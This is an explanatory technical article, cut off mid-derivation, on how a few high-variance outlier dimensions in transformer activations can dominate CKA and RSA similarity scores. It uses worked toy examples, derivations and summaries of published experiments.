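# How a Few High-Variance Dimensions Distort CKA and Representational Similarity Analysis

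## What do CKA and RSA measure, and what is an outlier dimension?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, represent the same inputs. Researchers use them to test whether separately trained models have learned similar things, at what depth a network's processing changes, and whether an artificial network's activations resemble brain recordings. Both scores depend on how widely the activations spread in each direction. In transformers, the architecture used in current language models, activations often spread far more along a few coordinates than along all the others, and the score can then depend almost entirely on those few.

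### Comparing arrangements instead of coordinates

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Stacking the vectors for n inputs gives an activation matrix with one row per input and one column per dimension. A dimension is one coordinate of the vector as the model stores it. In work on language models, a row may stand for a whole sentence or a single token, which is a word or part of a word.

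Two activation matrices over the same inputs have matching rows, but their columns do not match. Dimension 5 of one model has no counterpart in another, and the two models may have different numbers of dimensions. Neuroscientists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computional models against brain activity, but could not pair a model's units with single cells or with the small volumes of tissue that a scanner resolves. They proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities between stimuli instead of the activity patterns themselves. If a model and a brain region both place two faces close together and a house far from them, their representations are similar in that respect, even if their units do not correspond. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save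 You*, explain that the method describes an input by its relations to the other inputs rather than by the dimensions that encode it.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, applied CKA, an existing index from statistics, to neural networks. For their main evidence, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points, then checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several variants of canonical correlation analysis, the earlier favourite. Linear CKA had no such advantage on transformer encoders, where every index did reasonably well and two others did slightly better than the rest.

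### Linear CKA, step by step

A toy case with three inputs (a, b and c) and two dimensions per layer is small enough to work by hand.

| Input | Layer X | Layer Y | X, centred | Y, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| b | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| c | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

We first centre each matrix by subtracting each column's mean, so that every dimension averages zero over the inputs. The right half of the table shows the centred matrices, which we call X and Y from here on.

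Next, form a Gram matrix for each layer, the table of inner products between the vectors of every pair of inputs. In symbols, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. An entry is positive when two inputs depart from the average in similar directions and negative when they depart in opposite ones. The diagonal holds each input's squared distance from the average. For the toy layers,

K = [1, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 1]

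L = [2, −1, −1; −1, 1, 0; −1, 0, 1]

with semicolons between rows. Both tables are three by three because there are three inputs, and would be so however many dimensions each layer had.

Finally, read each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. In the toy case, the numerator is 7 and each norm in the denominator is √10, so CKA is 0.7.

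The same number comes out of a calculation that never compares inputs at all:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The table YᵀX has an entry for each pair of dimensions, one from Y and one from X. Up to a constant factor, the entry is their covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together over the inputs. In the toy case the four entries are 2, 1, −1 and 1, whose squares again sum to 7. The two formulas are algebraically equal, but the covariance version makes it easier to see where distortion could arise, since a dimension with very large variance puts a very large entry into these tables.

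Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it equals 1 when the two centred layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a version that replaces inner products with a Gaussian function of distance. It gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear version by default.

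Principal components give another way to write CKA. The first principal component of a layer's centred activations is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In toy layer X, the first component runs diagonally between the two dimensions and carries three quarters of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA compares every component of one layer with every component of the other and gives more weight to those with higher variance.

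### RSA as two choices

RSA starts from a dissimilarity matrix, the table of distances between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. The table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only the half above the diagonal carries information. RSA lists the distances in that half for each layer and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), over all pairs i < j

The definition leaves the researcher to choose both the distance d and the correlation, so two papers that both report "RSA" may have computed rather different things. Common distances are Euclidean distance, cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors, computed across their dimensions). The two lists of distances are usually compared with Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight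 line relates them, or Spearman correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks and so measures only how well their order agrees. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the original proposal used Pearson correlation to compute the distances and Spearman correlation to compare them. Khaous and Wisniewski use cosine distance and Spearman correlation for the speech models they study.

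With Euclidean distance, the toy layers give:

| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| a and c | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| b and c | 2.24 | 1.41 |

The close pair is a and c in layer X, but b and c in layer Y. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −0.5, while CKA for the same two layers is 0.7.

Most of the gap comes from the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, which are squared lengths and so cannot be negative. They contribute 5 of the 7 in CKA's numerator, while RSA leaves them out. RSA also uses only three distances here, so a single difference in which pair is closest can change the sign of the correlation. With a thousand inputs, there would be 499,500 distances and the correlation would be much more stable. Even then, CKA and RSA scores would be on different scales, so a score of 0.7 would not mean the same thing for both.

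### What leaves the scores unchanged

Linear CKA stays the same under any rotation or reflection of a layer's activation space, including a reordering of its dimensions. It also stays the same if we multiply the whole layer by a constant or add a constant to a dimension, since centring removes the added constant.

Which transformations leave RSA unchanged depends on the distance it uses. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that Euclidean distances don't change when the representations are rotated or constants are added to their dimensions. Uniform rescaling multiplies all Euclidean distances by the same factor, which the correlation step cancels. Cosine distance is unchanged by rotation and uniform rescaling, but not by adding a constant to a dimension. Correlation distance is unchanged by reordering the dimensions but not by rotations in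 general, because it subtracts from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, which a rotation can change.

All of these versions are sensitive to the rescaling of a single dimension. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which examines both measures as tools for comparing networks with brains, lists unequal scaling of axes among the factors that change raw RSA and raw CKA. Doubling only the first dimension of toy layer X raises CKA from 0.70 to 0.80. Euclidean RSA rises from −0.5 to 0.21 with Pearson correlation, and to 0 with Spearman.

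Kornblith and colleagues deliberately gave CKA this sensitivity. Any invertible linear transformation breaks down into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis, and another rotation, so an index that ignored both rotations and single-axis rescaling would ignore every such transformation. They proved that such an index cannot distinguish between any two representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. They also thought that scale carries information, because networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first. A measure that weights large and tiny components equally loses this information. The argument assumes that large variance marks something the network has learned about its inputs, which is questionable for transformers.

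### Outlier dimensions in transformers

An outlier dimension is one whose mean or variance is far larger than that of most others in the same layer. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues gave an early account of them in *BERT Busters* (2021). They found two, numbers 308 and 381, in the same positions across layers of BERT-base, a 2018 Google language model with 768 dimensions per layer. They identified these dimensions by their unusually large parameters in layer normalization, the operation that rescales a layer's output. In a brief check, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at these positions.

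Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called outlier dimensions "rogue dimensions" and reported an extreme case. In the final layer of the language model XLNet, dimension 667 has a mean activation of 180. The other 767 dimensions average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A mean of 180 is not enough to predict how a dimension will affect a similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a dimension can be large and nearly constant, which shifts every vector by about the same amount, or it can vary greatly around any mean, including zero. A dimension can also have ordinary values on almost every token and extreme values on one or two. The invented columns below, each holding one dimension's values over five tokens, show why these differences matter.

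| Token | Large constant | Large variance throughout | Large on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 140 | 17,664 |
| 2 | 180 | 210 | 3 |
| 3 | 180 | 165 | −2 |
| 4 | 180 | 225 | 1 |
| 5 | 180 | 160 | −3 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 32 | 7,066 |

A constant column cannot affect linear CKA, because centring turns it into zeros, and it cancels out of Euclidean distances too. But it can affect cosine distance on uncentred activations. Adding 180 to the first dimension of toy layer X gives every pair of inputs a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

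Some outlier dimensions have large variance, which centring does not remove. XLNet's dimension 667 has both a large variance and a large mean. Timkey and van Schijndel found exceptionally high variance in the outlier dimensions of the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2. After they subtracted the mean, one to three dimensions still drove most of the variation in cosine similarity.

An extreme value that appears in a fixed dimension on only a few tokens is called a massive activation. The affected token is usually the first in the text, which also tends to be a "sink" that draws much of the attention in later layers. A common criterion is an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median in the same token's vector. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found activations that meet this criterion in 20 of 24 recent open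 models. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the peak is 17,664 against a median of 3.14, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it is 43,008 against 5.94. If one token out of 1,000 had a value of 17,664 and the other 999 had unremarkable values, the dimension would still have a standard deviation of about 558. Variance computed over all tokens therefore cannot distinguish this dimension from one whose values vary widely across all tokens.

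Depth helps to distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models and found them only in intermediate layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks (two per layer), block 14 adds the extreme values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found no massive activations in the last layer of eight models. However, of the 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions in each model's last layer, they found between 4 and 38 with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Llama 3 8B has 12 of these dimensions, on average about 12 standard deviations above the mean. The test is based on typical size rather than variance, so some of these dimensions could be closer to constant, and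 the counts don't directly measure the risk for CKA.

Researchers have proposed different causes for different kinds of outlier. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) linked the size of outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training text. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to the normalization and feed-forward weights of a single layer. Training also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that lacks the usual outliers and whose developers had replaced Adam, the standard optimizer.

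Large activations can also dominate the principal components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how language models encode words, measured activations near 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance at those depths. Models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds of components. Llama 3 8B was in the gradual group, and its activations peaked at 30 to 40, even though Sun and colleagues list it among the models with massive activations. The most likely explanation is that the sample of words left out the token that carries the massive activations.

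## How can one dimension set a CKA score?

Linear CKA weights the similarity between two principal components, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. A component with large variance in both layers is therefore weighted by roughly the square of its variance, so a dimension with a few dozen times the variance of its neighbours can outweigh hundreds of them combined.

### The score as a sum over pairs of components

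A principal component gives each input a coordinate along one direction of the activation space. We can write the i-th component of a centred layer X as a list of n coordinates, one per input. Let λᵢ be the sum of their squares, which is proportional to the component's variance, and let uᵢ be the same list rescaled to length 1. The Gram matrix then splits into one table per component:

K = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

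Layer Y splits in the same way, with μⱼ in place of λᵢ and wⱼ in place of uᵢ. Multiplying the matching entries of uᵢuᵢᵀ and wⱼwⱼᵀ and adding them up gives (uᵢ·wⱼ)². Because both layers are centred, uᵢ·wⱼ is the Pearson correlation between the two components over the inputs. Components of the same layer are uncorrelated, so ‖K‖² is just the sum of the λᵢ². Putting these together gives a formula that Kornblith and colleagues used to compare CKA with older measures:

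CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / ( √Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ² )

In the toy case from the previous section, each layer has two components, with sums of squares 3 and 1. The four pairs contribute as follows.

| Component of X | Component of Y | Weight λᵢμⱼ | Squared correlation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

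The contributions add up to 7 and the denominator is √10 · √10 = 10, so the score is again 0.7. The two large components correlate no better than the two small ones, but their agreement counts nine times as much.

The mean-squared form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has no such weights. It divides the sum of the squared correlations, here 2, by the number of components, so the toy layers get a perfect score of 1. Any two layers with two independent dimensions over three inputs would get the same score. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA, with normalized eigenvalue terms added. Those terms prevent this automatic perfect score, but they also let one component dominate the result.

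### When one component dominates both layers

Suppose the first component holds nearly all the variance in each layer. Every weight except λ₁μ₁ is then negligible, and the denominator is close to λ₁μ₁ too. The two cancel, and what remains is

CKA(X, Y) ≈ (u₁·w₁)²

the squared cosine between the two leading components. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, pointed out this limit while studying image networks in which many consecutive layers share a dominant component. A comparison between two layers with hundreds of dimensions each has become a squared correlation between two columns of numbers. If the leading components correlate at 0.9, CKA is about 0.81, and if they correlate at 0.3 it is about 0.09. The other dimensions could agree perfectly or not at all without changing either figure much.

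An outlier dimension with large variance is enough to produce a dominant principal component, because the first principal component has at least as much variance as any single dimension. If the outlier is uncorrelated with the other dimensions, it is itself a principal component. A dominant component can also come from many ordinary dimensions that rise and fall together, or from a handful of extreme inputs.

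### The square-root threshold

How large does the outlier have to be? Take a layer with one dimension of variance v and d others of variance 1, all uncorrelated. The total variance is v + d, but CKA depends on the squared variances, which add up to v² + d. The outlier accounts for more than half of that sum once

v > √d

In BERT-base, there would be 767 dimensions besides the outlier, so the threshold would be about 28. At that point the outlier has only 3.5% of the layer's variance, and its standard deviation is 5.3 times that of the others. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 64, at which the outlier has 1.5% of the variance. An outlier therefore needs a smaller share of the variance to reach the threshold in a wider layer.

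Variance in real layers is not spread so evenly over the ordinary dimensions, and this raises the threshold. The participation ratio measures how even the spread is:

P = (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ²

The participation ratio equals d when d components have equal variance and 1 when a single component has all of it, so it estimates how many directions carry the variance. If the dimensions other than the outlier have total variance V and participation ratio P, their squared variances add up to V²/P. The outlier's squared variance, v², exceeds that sum when v > V/√P. For d dimensions with variance 1, V and P both equal d, and the threshold reduces to √d. With P = 50, the outlier would need about 12% of the layer's total variance.

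A participation ratio of 50 is plausible for some networks. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measured participation ratios in 170 pretrained image models and found an average of 52 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The flat calculation therefore underestimates how much variance an outlier needs, but even the corrected threshold is well below half of the total variance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first component holds 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. Even if a single second component held all the remaining variance, the first would account for more than 99% of the sum of squared variances. In the model's final block, the first component holds only 11% of the variance, but it would still account for more than half of that sum if the remaining variance had a participation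 ratio above about 65.

How much one dimension dominates also depends on what counts as an input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in DINOv2-base, an image transformer, the first component holds 96% of the variance across image patches. With registers, extra tokens where the model can put its extreme values instead, the share drops to about 4%. Yet Raju found that DINOv2 models had an average participation ratio of about 99 on CIFAR-10, the highest of 36 model families. The results probably differ because Raju used one row per image, while the 96% figure comes from using one row per patch.

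### One outlier, scores near 1 and near 0

An invented example with 768 dimensions shows how far the score can move in either direction. In layer X, 767 dimensions have variance 1, one outlier has variance 1000, and no two dimensions are correlated. The outlier accounts for 57% of the total variance, and its standard deviation is about 32 times that of each other dimension. The layer's participation ratio is 3.1.

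Suppose first that layer Y has an identical outlier, but that its other 767 dimensions have nothing to do with those of X. Only the outliers correlate, so the numerator of CKA is 1000². The denominator is 1000² + 767, and

CKA = 1,000,000 / 1,000,767 ≈ 0.999

One outlier dimension out of 768 produces a CKA score that most readers would take as proof that the two layers' representations are nearly identical. If we removed the outlier from both layers, CKA would be 0.

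Now suppose that Y has exactly the same dimensions as X, except that its copy of the outlier has variance 1 instead of 1000. Each dimension correlates perfectly with its counterpart, and

CKA = (1000 · 1 + 767) / (√1,000,767 · √768) ≈ 0.06

Here the two layers contain the same information, and multiplying one column by 32 would make them identical, but their CKA score is so low that they appear almost unrelated.

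The score can fall further. If each layer has an outlier of variance 1000, the two outliers are unrelated, and the other 767 dimensions match perfectly, CKA is 767 / 1,000,767, or about 0.0008.

Smaller outliers have the same effects to a lesser degree. In the table's "only the outlier matches" column, both layers have an outlier of the given variance. In the last column, all the dimensions match, but the outlier has the given variance in one layer and variance 1 in the other.

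| Outlier's variance | Share of total variance | CKA if only the outlier matches | CKA if everything matches except the outlier's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 28 | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 12% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 1000 | 57% | 0.999 | 0.06 |

An outlier dimension with only 12% of the variance can produce a CKA score of 0.93 between two layers that share nothing else.

Changing the scale of one dimension can lower CKA without changing what a network computes. If the next layer is linear and no normalization comes in between, we could multiply one dimension by 32 and divide the next layer's weights on that dimension by 32. The output would be the same, but CKA between the old and new activations would be 0.06. *Contravariance Theory* proves more generally that some pairs of networks compute the same function and match exactly under the paper's own definition of alignment,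 yet have raw linear CKA that tends to zero.

When two layers have the same components and one of them spreads its variance equally over all d, CKA falls to √(P/d), where P is the participation ratio of the other layer. In the example, √(3.1/768) is about 0.06.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives nearly the same expression another way. It starts with a table of similarities between m inputs and applies an increasing function to every entry, which leaves each input's neighbours in the same order. As the function becomes steeper, the distances between inputs approach equality, and CKA with the original table tends to √(P/(m − 1)). With 1,001 inputs and a participation ratio of 10, the limit is 0.1, even though both tables rank every input's neighbours identically.

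All the scores in the example are population values, meaning they assume unlimited inputs. With a finite sample, unrelated dimensions correlate slightly by chance, and CKA squares these correlations, so they all count as agreement. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows this with random matrices, whose ordinary CKA depends strongly on the ratio of dimensions to inputs. If we drew 1,000 inputs from a normal distribution, the 767 unrelated dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.43 on their own instead of 0. The score of 0.999 would hardly change, and the score of 0.06 would rise to about 0.08.

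### Deleting components from BERT

The decomposition also tells us what happens to CKA when we delete components from a layer and compare the result with the original. The surviving components match perfectly and the deleted ones contribute nothing, so the score is

CKA = √( sum of λᵢ² over surviving components / sum of λᵢ² over all components )

In the invented example, we could delete all 767 ordinary dimensions and still get 0.9996.

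In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the principal components of one BERT-base layer's activations one by one, starting with the lowest-variance ones. At each stage they measured the dissimilarity between the full layer and the remaining components. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative sentences, to check how much usable information had been lost.

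They needed a standard for when a dissimilarity is large enough to matter, and used the average dissimilarity between BERT models trained from different random seeds. A deletion was "detectable" once it changed the layer more than a change of seed would. They compared CKA with two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, which makes it depend on variance more nearly linearly. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages the canonical correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activations. In BERT's last layer the results were:

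| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

With all 768 components, the classifier was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA registered a change, only about 23 components were left and the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

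Ding and colleagues explain the result through the formula. If two layers differ only in their singular values (the square roots of the λᵢ), Procrustes distance depends on the squared differences between those values. CKA depends on products of their squares, so it is quartic in the singular values and the largest ones dominate it.

However, the 97% figure reflects both how little CKA responds to small components and how much it differs between seeds. If CKA between two seeds were 0.9, a deletion would become detectable only when the surviving components held less than 81% of the sum of squared variances. The test also doesn't isolate outlier dimensions. BERT has them, but Ding and colleagues deleted components starting with those of lowest variance and did not check which dimensions the top components came from.

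In a follow-up that avoided the seed baseline, Ding and colleagues made 140 versions of a layer by applying 14 levels of deletion to each of ten BERT models. They checked whether versions with larger dissimilarity scores also lost more classifier accuracy, and repeated this for each of the last five layers. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA, so CKA tracked the damage, but less closely than the other two measures. When the versions differed in depth and seed instead of deleted components, CKA had the highest correlation on the same sentiment task, at 0.91 against 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA.

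Later experiments with other data agree with the formula. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) took five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of the same variance, and compared the altered data with the original. They derived that each replacement should lower CKA by the component's squared variance divided by the sum of all the components' squared variances, and the measured scores closely matched this prediction.

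Raju instead deleted from the top of the spectrum. In synthetic data whose singular values fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, removing only the first component reduced CKA from 1 to 0.27, close to the 0.28 that the deletion formula gives. That component held about 61% of the variance, and the other 39% was unchanged. In a companion test, Raju did not alter the components that explained 90% of the variance and added noise only to the rest. Small amounts of noise left CKA above 0.999, but larger amounts lowered it.

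### Should high variance count for more?

Ding and colleagues treat insensitivity to small components as a failure, but Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024) write in *Normalized Space Alignment* that a good similarity index should be robust to the loss of low-variance components and sensitive to the loss of high-variance ones. They repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18, an image network, with their own measure, NSA, which compares distances between inputs after scaling each layer by its longest vector. Averaged over the first and last layers, the detection thresholds were 90.25% for NSA, 96% for a measure based on topology and 99% for CKA. They count NSA's lower threshold as an advantage, so they disagree with Ding and colleagues about how much a measure should ignore, but neither group defends a threshold as high as CKA's.

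Kornblith and colleagues offer some evidence that the high-variance components are the ones worth comparing. In two image networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, they found that agreement was largely confined to the components with the most variance. The shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layer itself, with about ten dimensions just before the output, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. In these networks, weighting by variance emphasizes what training reliably produces over what differs from seed to seed.

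The PWCCA results show a problem with less weighting. Ding and colleagues compared layers of BERT models trained from different seeds and found that, under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish the matching layer in the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization puts noise mainly into unimportant components, and that CCA-based measures give those components too much weight.

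There is also a functional argument for CKA. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. We can check a simple case by hand, in which each input gets a random target value, z lists these values, and a readout weights each dimension by its covariance with the target. The readout's outputs are Kz for layer X and Lz for layer Y, and their inner product, averaged over random targets, is ⟨K, L⟩, the numerator of CKA. But this readout relies on high-variance dimensions because we defined its weights as covariances. An ordinary least-squares readout would compensate for differences in scale, and the same averaging would then give the numerator of CCA. The argument gives CKA a meaning in terms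 of decoding, but it doesn't establish which kind of readout a network's later layers resemble.

The main objection is that variance can be a poor guide to what a network uses. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent features of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (nonlinear). Both features had the same role in the task, but the easy one explained about ten times as much variance in the network's activations. Since CKA squares variances, agreement on the easy feature would count about a hundred times as much. An earlier paper on the same phenomenon, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), points out that two systems may look misleadingly similar because both represent simple features strongly, or may compute the same thing but look different because only one does.

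Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with brain recordings from monkeys. The monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. Even when CKA was close to 1, a classifier could not identify the cue from the artificial data as accurately as from the recordings. The artificial data reproduced the recordings' largest components first and the smaller ones only at very high scores. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that this order may partly reflect the optimization method, but the final data sets show that data can have a near-perfect CKA score and still lack some of the task information.

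In *Variance Is Not Importance*, a paper from the company fraQtl AI Research, Salfati (2026) measured how much low-variance directions contribute to a language model's predictions. After block 3 of GPT-2 (counting from 0), two of 768 principal directions held 90% of the variance. Salfati then kept only the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 47 in the intact model to 145 with 256 directions (about 99.9% of the variance) and 3,441 with eight (about 95%). By the deletion formula, CKA between the full activations and those eight directions would be above 0.99.

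Salfati also found that equal amounts of noise along different directions had roughly equal effects on the model's predictions, and concluded that importance is spread broadly. This does not follow, because the paper defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, so if sensitivity is uniform, importance is as concentrated as variance. The perplexity results, which don't depend on that definition, are good evidence that GPT-2 needs its low-variance directions. They provide little evidence about how much the two highest-variance directions matter, because Salfati did not run the opposite test of removing only those two.

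## How do the same dimensions affect RSA?

With squared Euclidean distance, an outlier dimension needs about the same variance to dominate RSA as to dominate CKA. Cosine and correlation distance are also vulnerable to distortion from a dimension's mean. The outlier enters RSA through the distance, which *ReSi*, a 2024 benchmark of similarity measures, calls the inner function. Changing only the outer function, the correlation between distance matrices, therefore does little to remove the outlier's effect.

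### Squared Euclidean distance

The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs is the sum of their squared gaps on every dimension:

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

Suppose a dimension has a normal distribution with variance v. The difference between two randomly chosen inputs on that dimension then has variance 2v, and the squared difference has mean 2v and variance 8v². Pearson correlation subtracts the mean distance, so only the variance of 8v² affects the score.

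If the layer also has d independent dimensions of variance 1, they contribute 8d to the variance of the distances. The outlier contributes more than all of them together once 8v² > 8d, or

v > √d

This is the threshold we found for CKA, and the similarity goes further. Take one dimension from each layer, with variances v and w and a correlation of ρ over the inputs. If the activations are jointly normal, this pair adds 8vwρ² to the covariance between the two lists of distances. The eights cancel when we divide by the standard deviations. If the dimensions within each layer are uncorrelated, what remains is

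RSA(X, Y) = Σₖ Σₗ vₖ wₗ ρₖₗ² / ( √Σₖvₖ² · √Σₗwₗ² )

which is the formula for linear CKA. With normal activations and unlimited inputs, the two scores are therefore equal.

The 768-dimension example from the previous section has one outlier of variance 1000 and 767 dimensions of variance 1. The ordinary dimensions add about 1,534 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of only 78. The outlier adds 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 2,828, so it supplies 57% of the average squared distance but 99.9% of the variance in squared distances. Two layers that share only the outlier get an RSA score of 0.999, and two layers that differ only in the outlier's scale get 0.06, as they did with CKA.

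Real dimensions are often not normally distributed. A dimension contributes 2(κ + 1)v² to the variance of the distances, where κ is its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives 8v² again. In this layer, an outlier with a kurtosis of 9 would pass the threshold at a variance of about 17.5, instead of 28. CKA's weights depend only on variance, so RSA can be more vulnerable than CKA when an outlier has heavy tails.

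Using ordinary Euclidean distance instead of its square compresses the largest distances, but this makes little difference in the example. Two layers that share only the outlier still score about 0.998.

### Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation limits the effect of extremely large distances, but it doesn't remove the influence of an outlier dimension. That dimension adds to the distance between every pair of inputs, so it affects the order of the distances before we rank them.

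Suppose three inputs have values of 0, 30 and 100 on the outlier dimension. The outlier adds 900, 4,900 and 10,000 to the three squared distances between them. The other dimensions could reverse the order of two of these distances only if their contributions to the two differed by more than 4,000. In the 768-dimension example, that contribution typically varies by 78 from pair to pair. The other dimensions can therefore change the order only among pairs with almost the same gap on the outlier.

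The table compares the two correlations on squared distances for several versions of the example. The Spearman figures are approximate.

| What the two layers share | Outlier's variance | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outlier | 100 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Only the outlier | 1000 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Everything except the outlier's scale | 1000 in one layer, 1 in the other | 0.06 | 0.1 |
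| Everything except the outlier | 1000 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

Ranking helps somewhat with the smaller outlier, though 0.76 is still a high score for two layers that have only one of 768 dimensions in common. It barely helps with the larger outlier. Ranking Euclidean distances gives the same result as ranking their squares, because squaring keeps them in the same order.

Choosing Spearman over Pearson correlation as the outer function can make little difference in practice. In the brain-imaging study *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), replacing Pearson with Spearman left the pattern of alignment across brain regions almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of results. CKA agreed less closely with the Pearson version, at 0.91. CKA gave higher alignment in one region of the visual cortex and lower alignment in early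 visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. The study did not look for outlier dimensions, so the close agreement between Pearson and Spearman does not show that both are right.

Taking ranks within each activation vector, before computing any distances, is a different operation and can limit an outlier's influence.

### Cosine and correlation distance

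Much of the RSA literature uses correlation distance rather than Euclidean distance. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) calls it the most used dissimilarity measure in RSA. Mehta and Bonner (2026) still use it in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, where they compute correlation distances between pairs of images and then take the Spearman correlation between networks and brain recordings.

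Consider a layer with 767 independent dimensions of mean 0 and variance 1, plus one dimension that equals 180 for every input. CKA ignores the constant dimension, but in an uncentred cosine it adds 180² = 32,400 to every inner product and to every squared length, while the other dimensions add about 767 to a squared length. The average cosine similarity is therefore

32,400 / (32,400 + 767) ≈ 0.977

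Nearly all pairs fall between 0.97 and 0.98. Without the constant, the average would be 0.

This compression doesn't necessarily ruin an RSA score. Both Pearson and Spearman correlation ignore a shift or a uniform rescaling of the distances, so a narrow range of similarities can still carry information about the other dimensions. What changes is the kind of distance we are measuring. When all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the cosine distance between two inputs is approximately

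1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≈ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2 · 180²)

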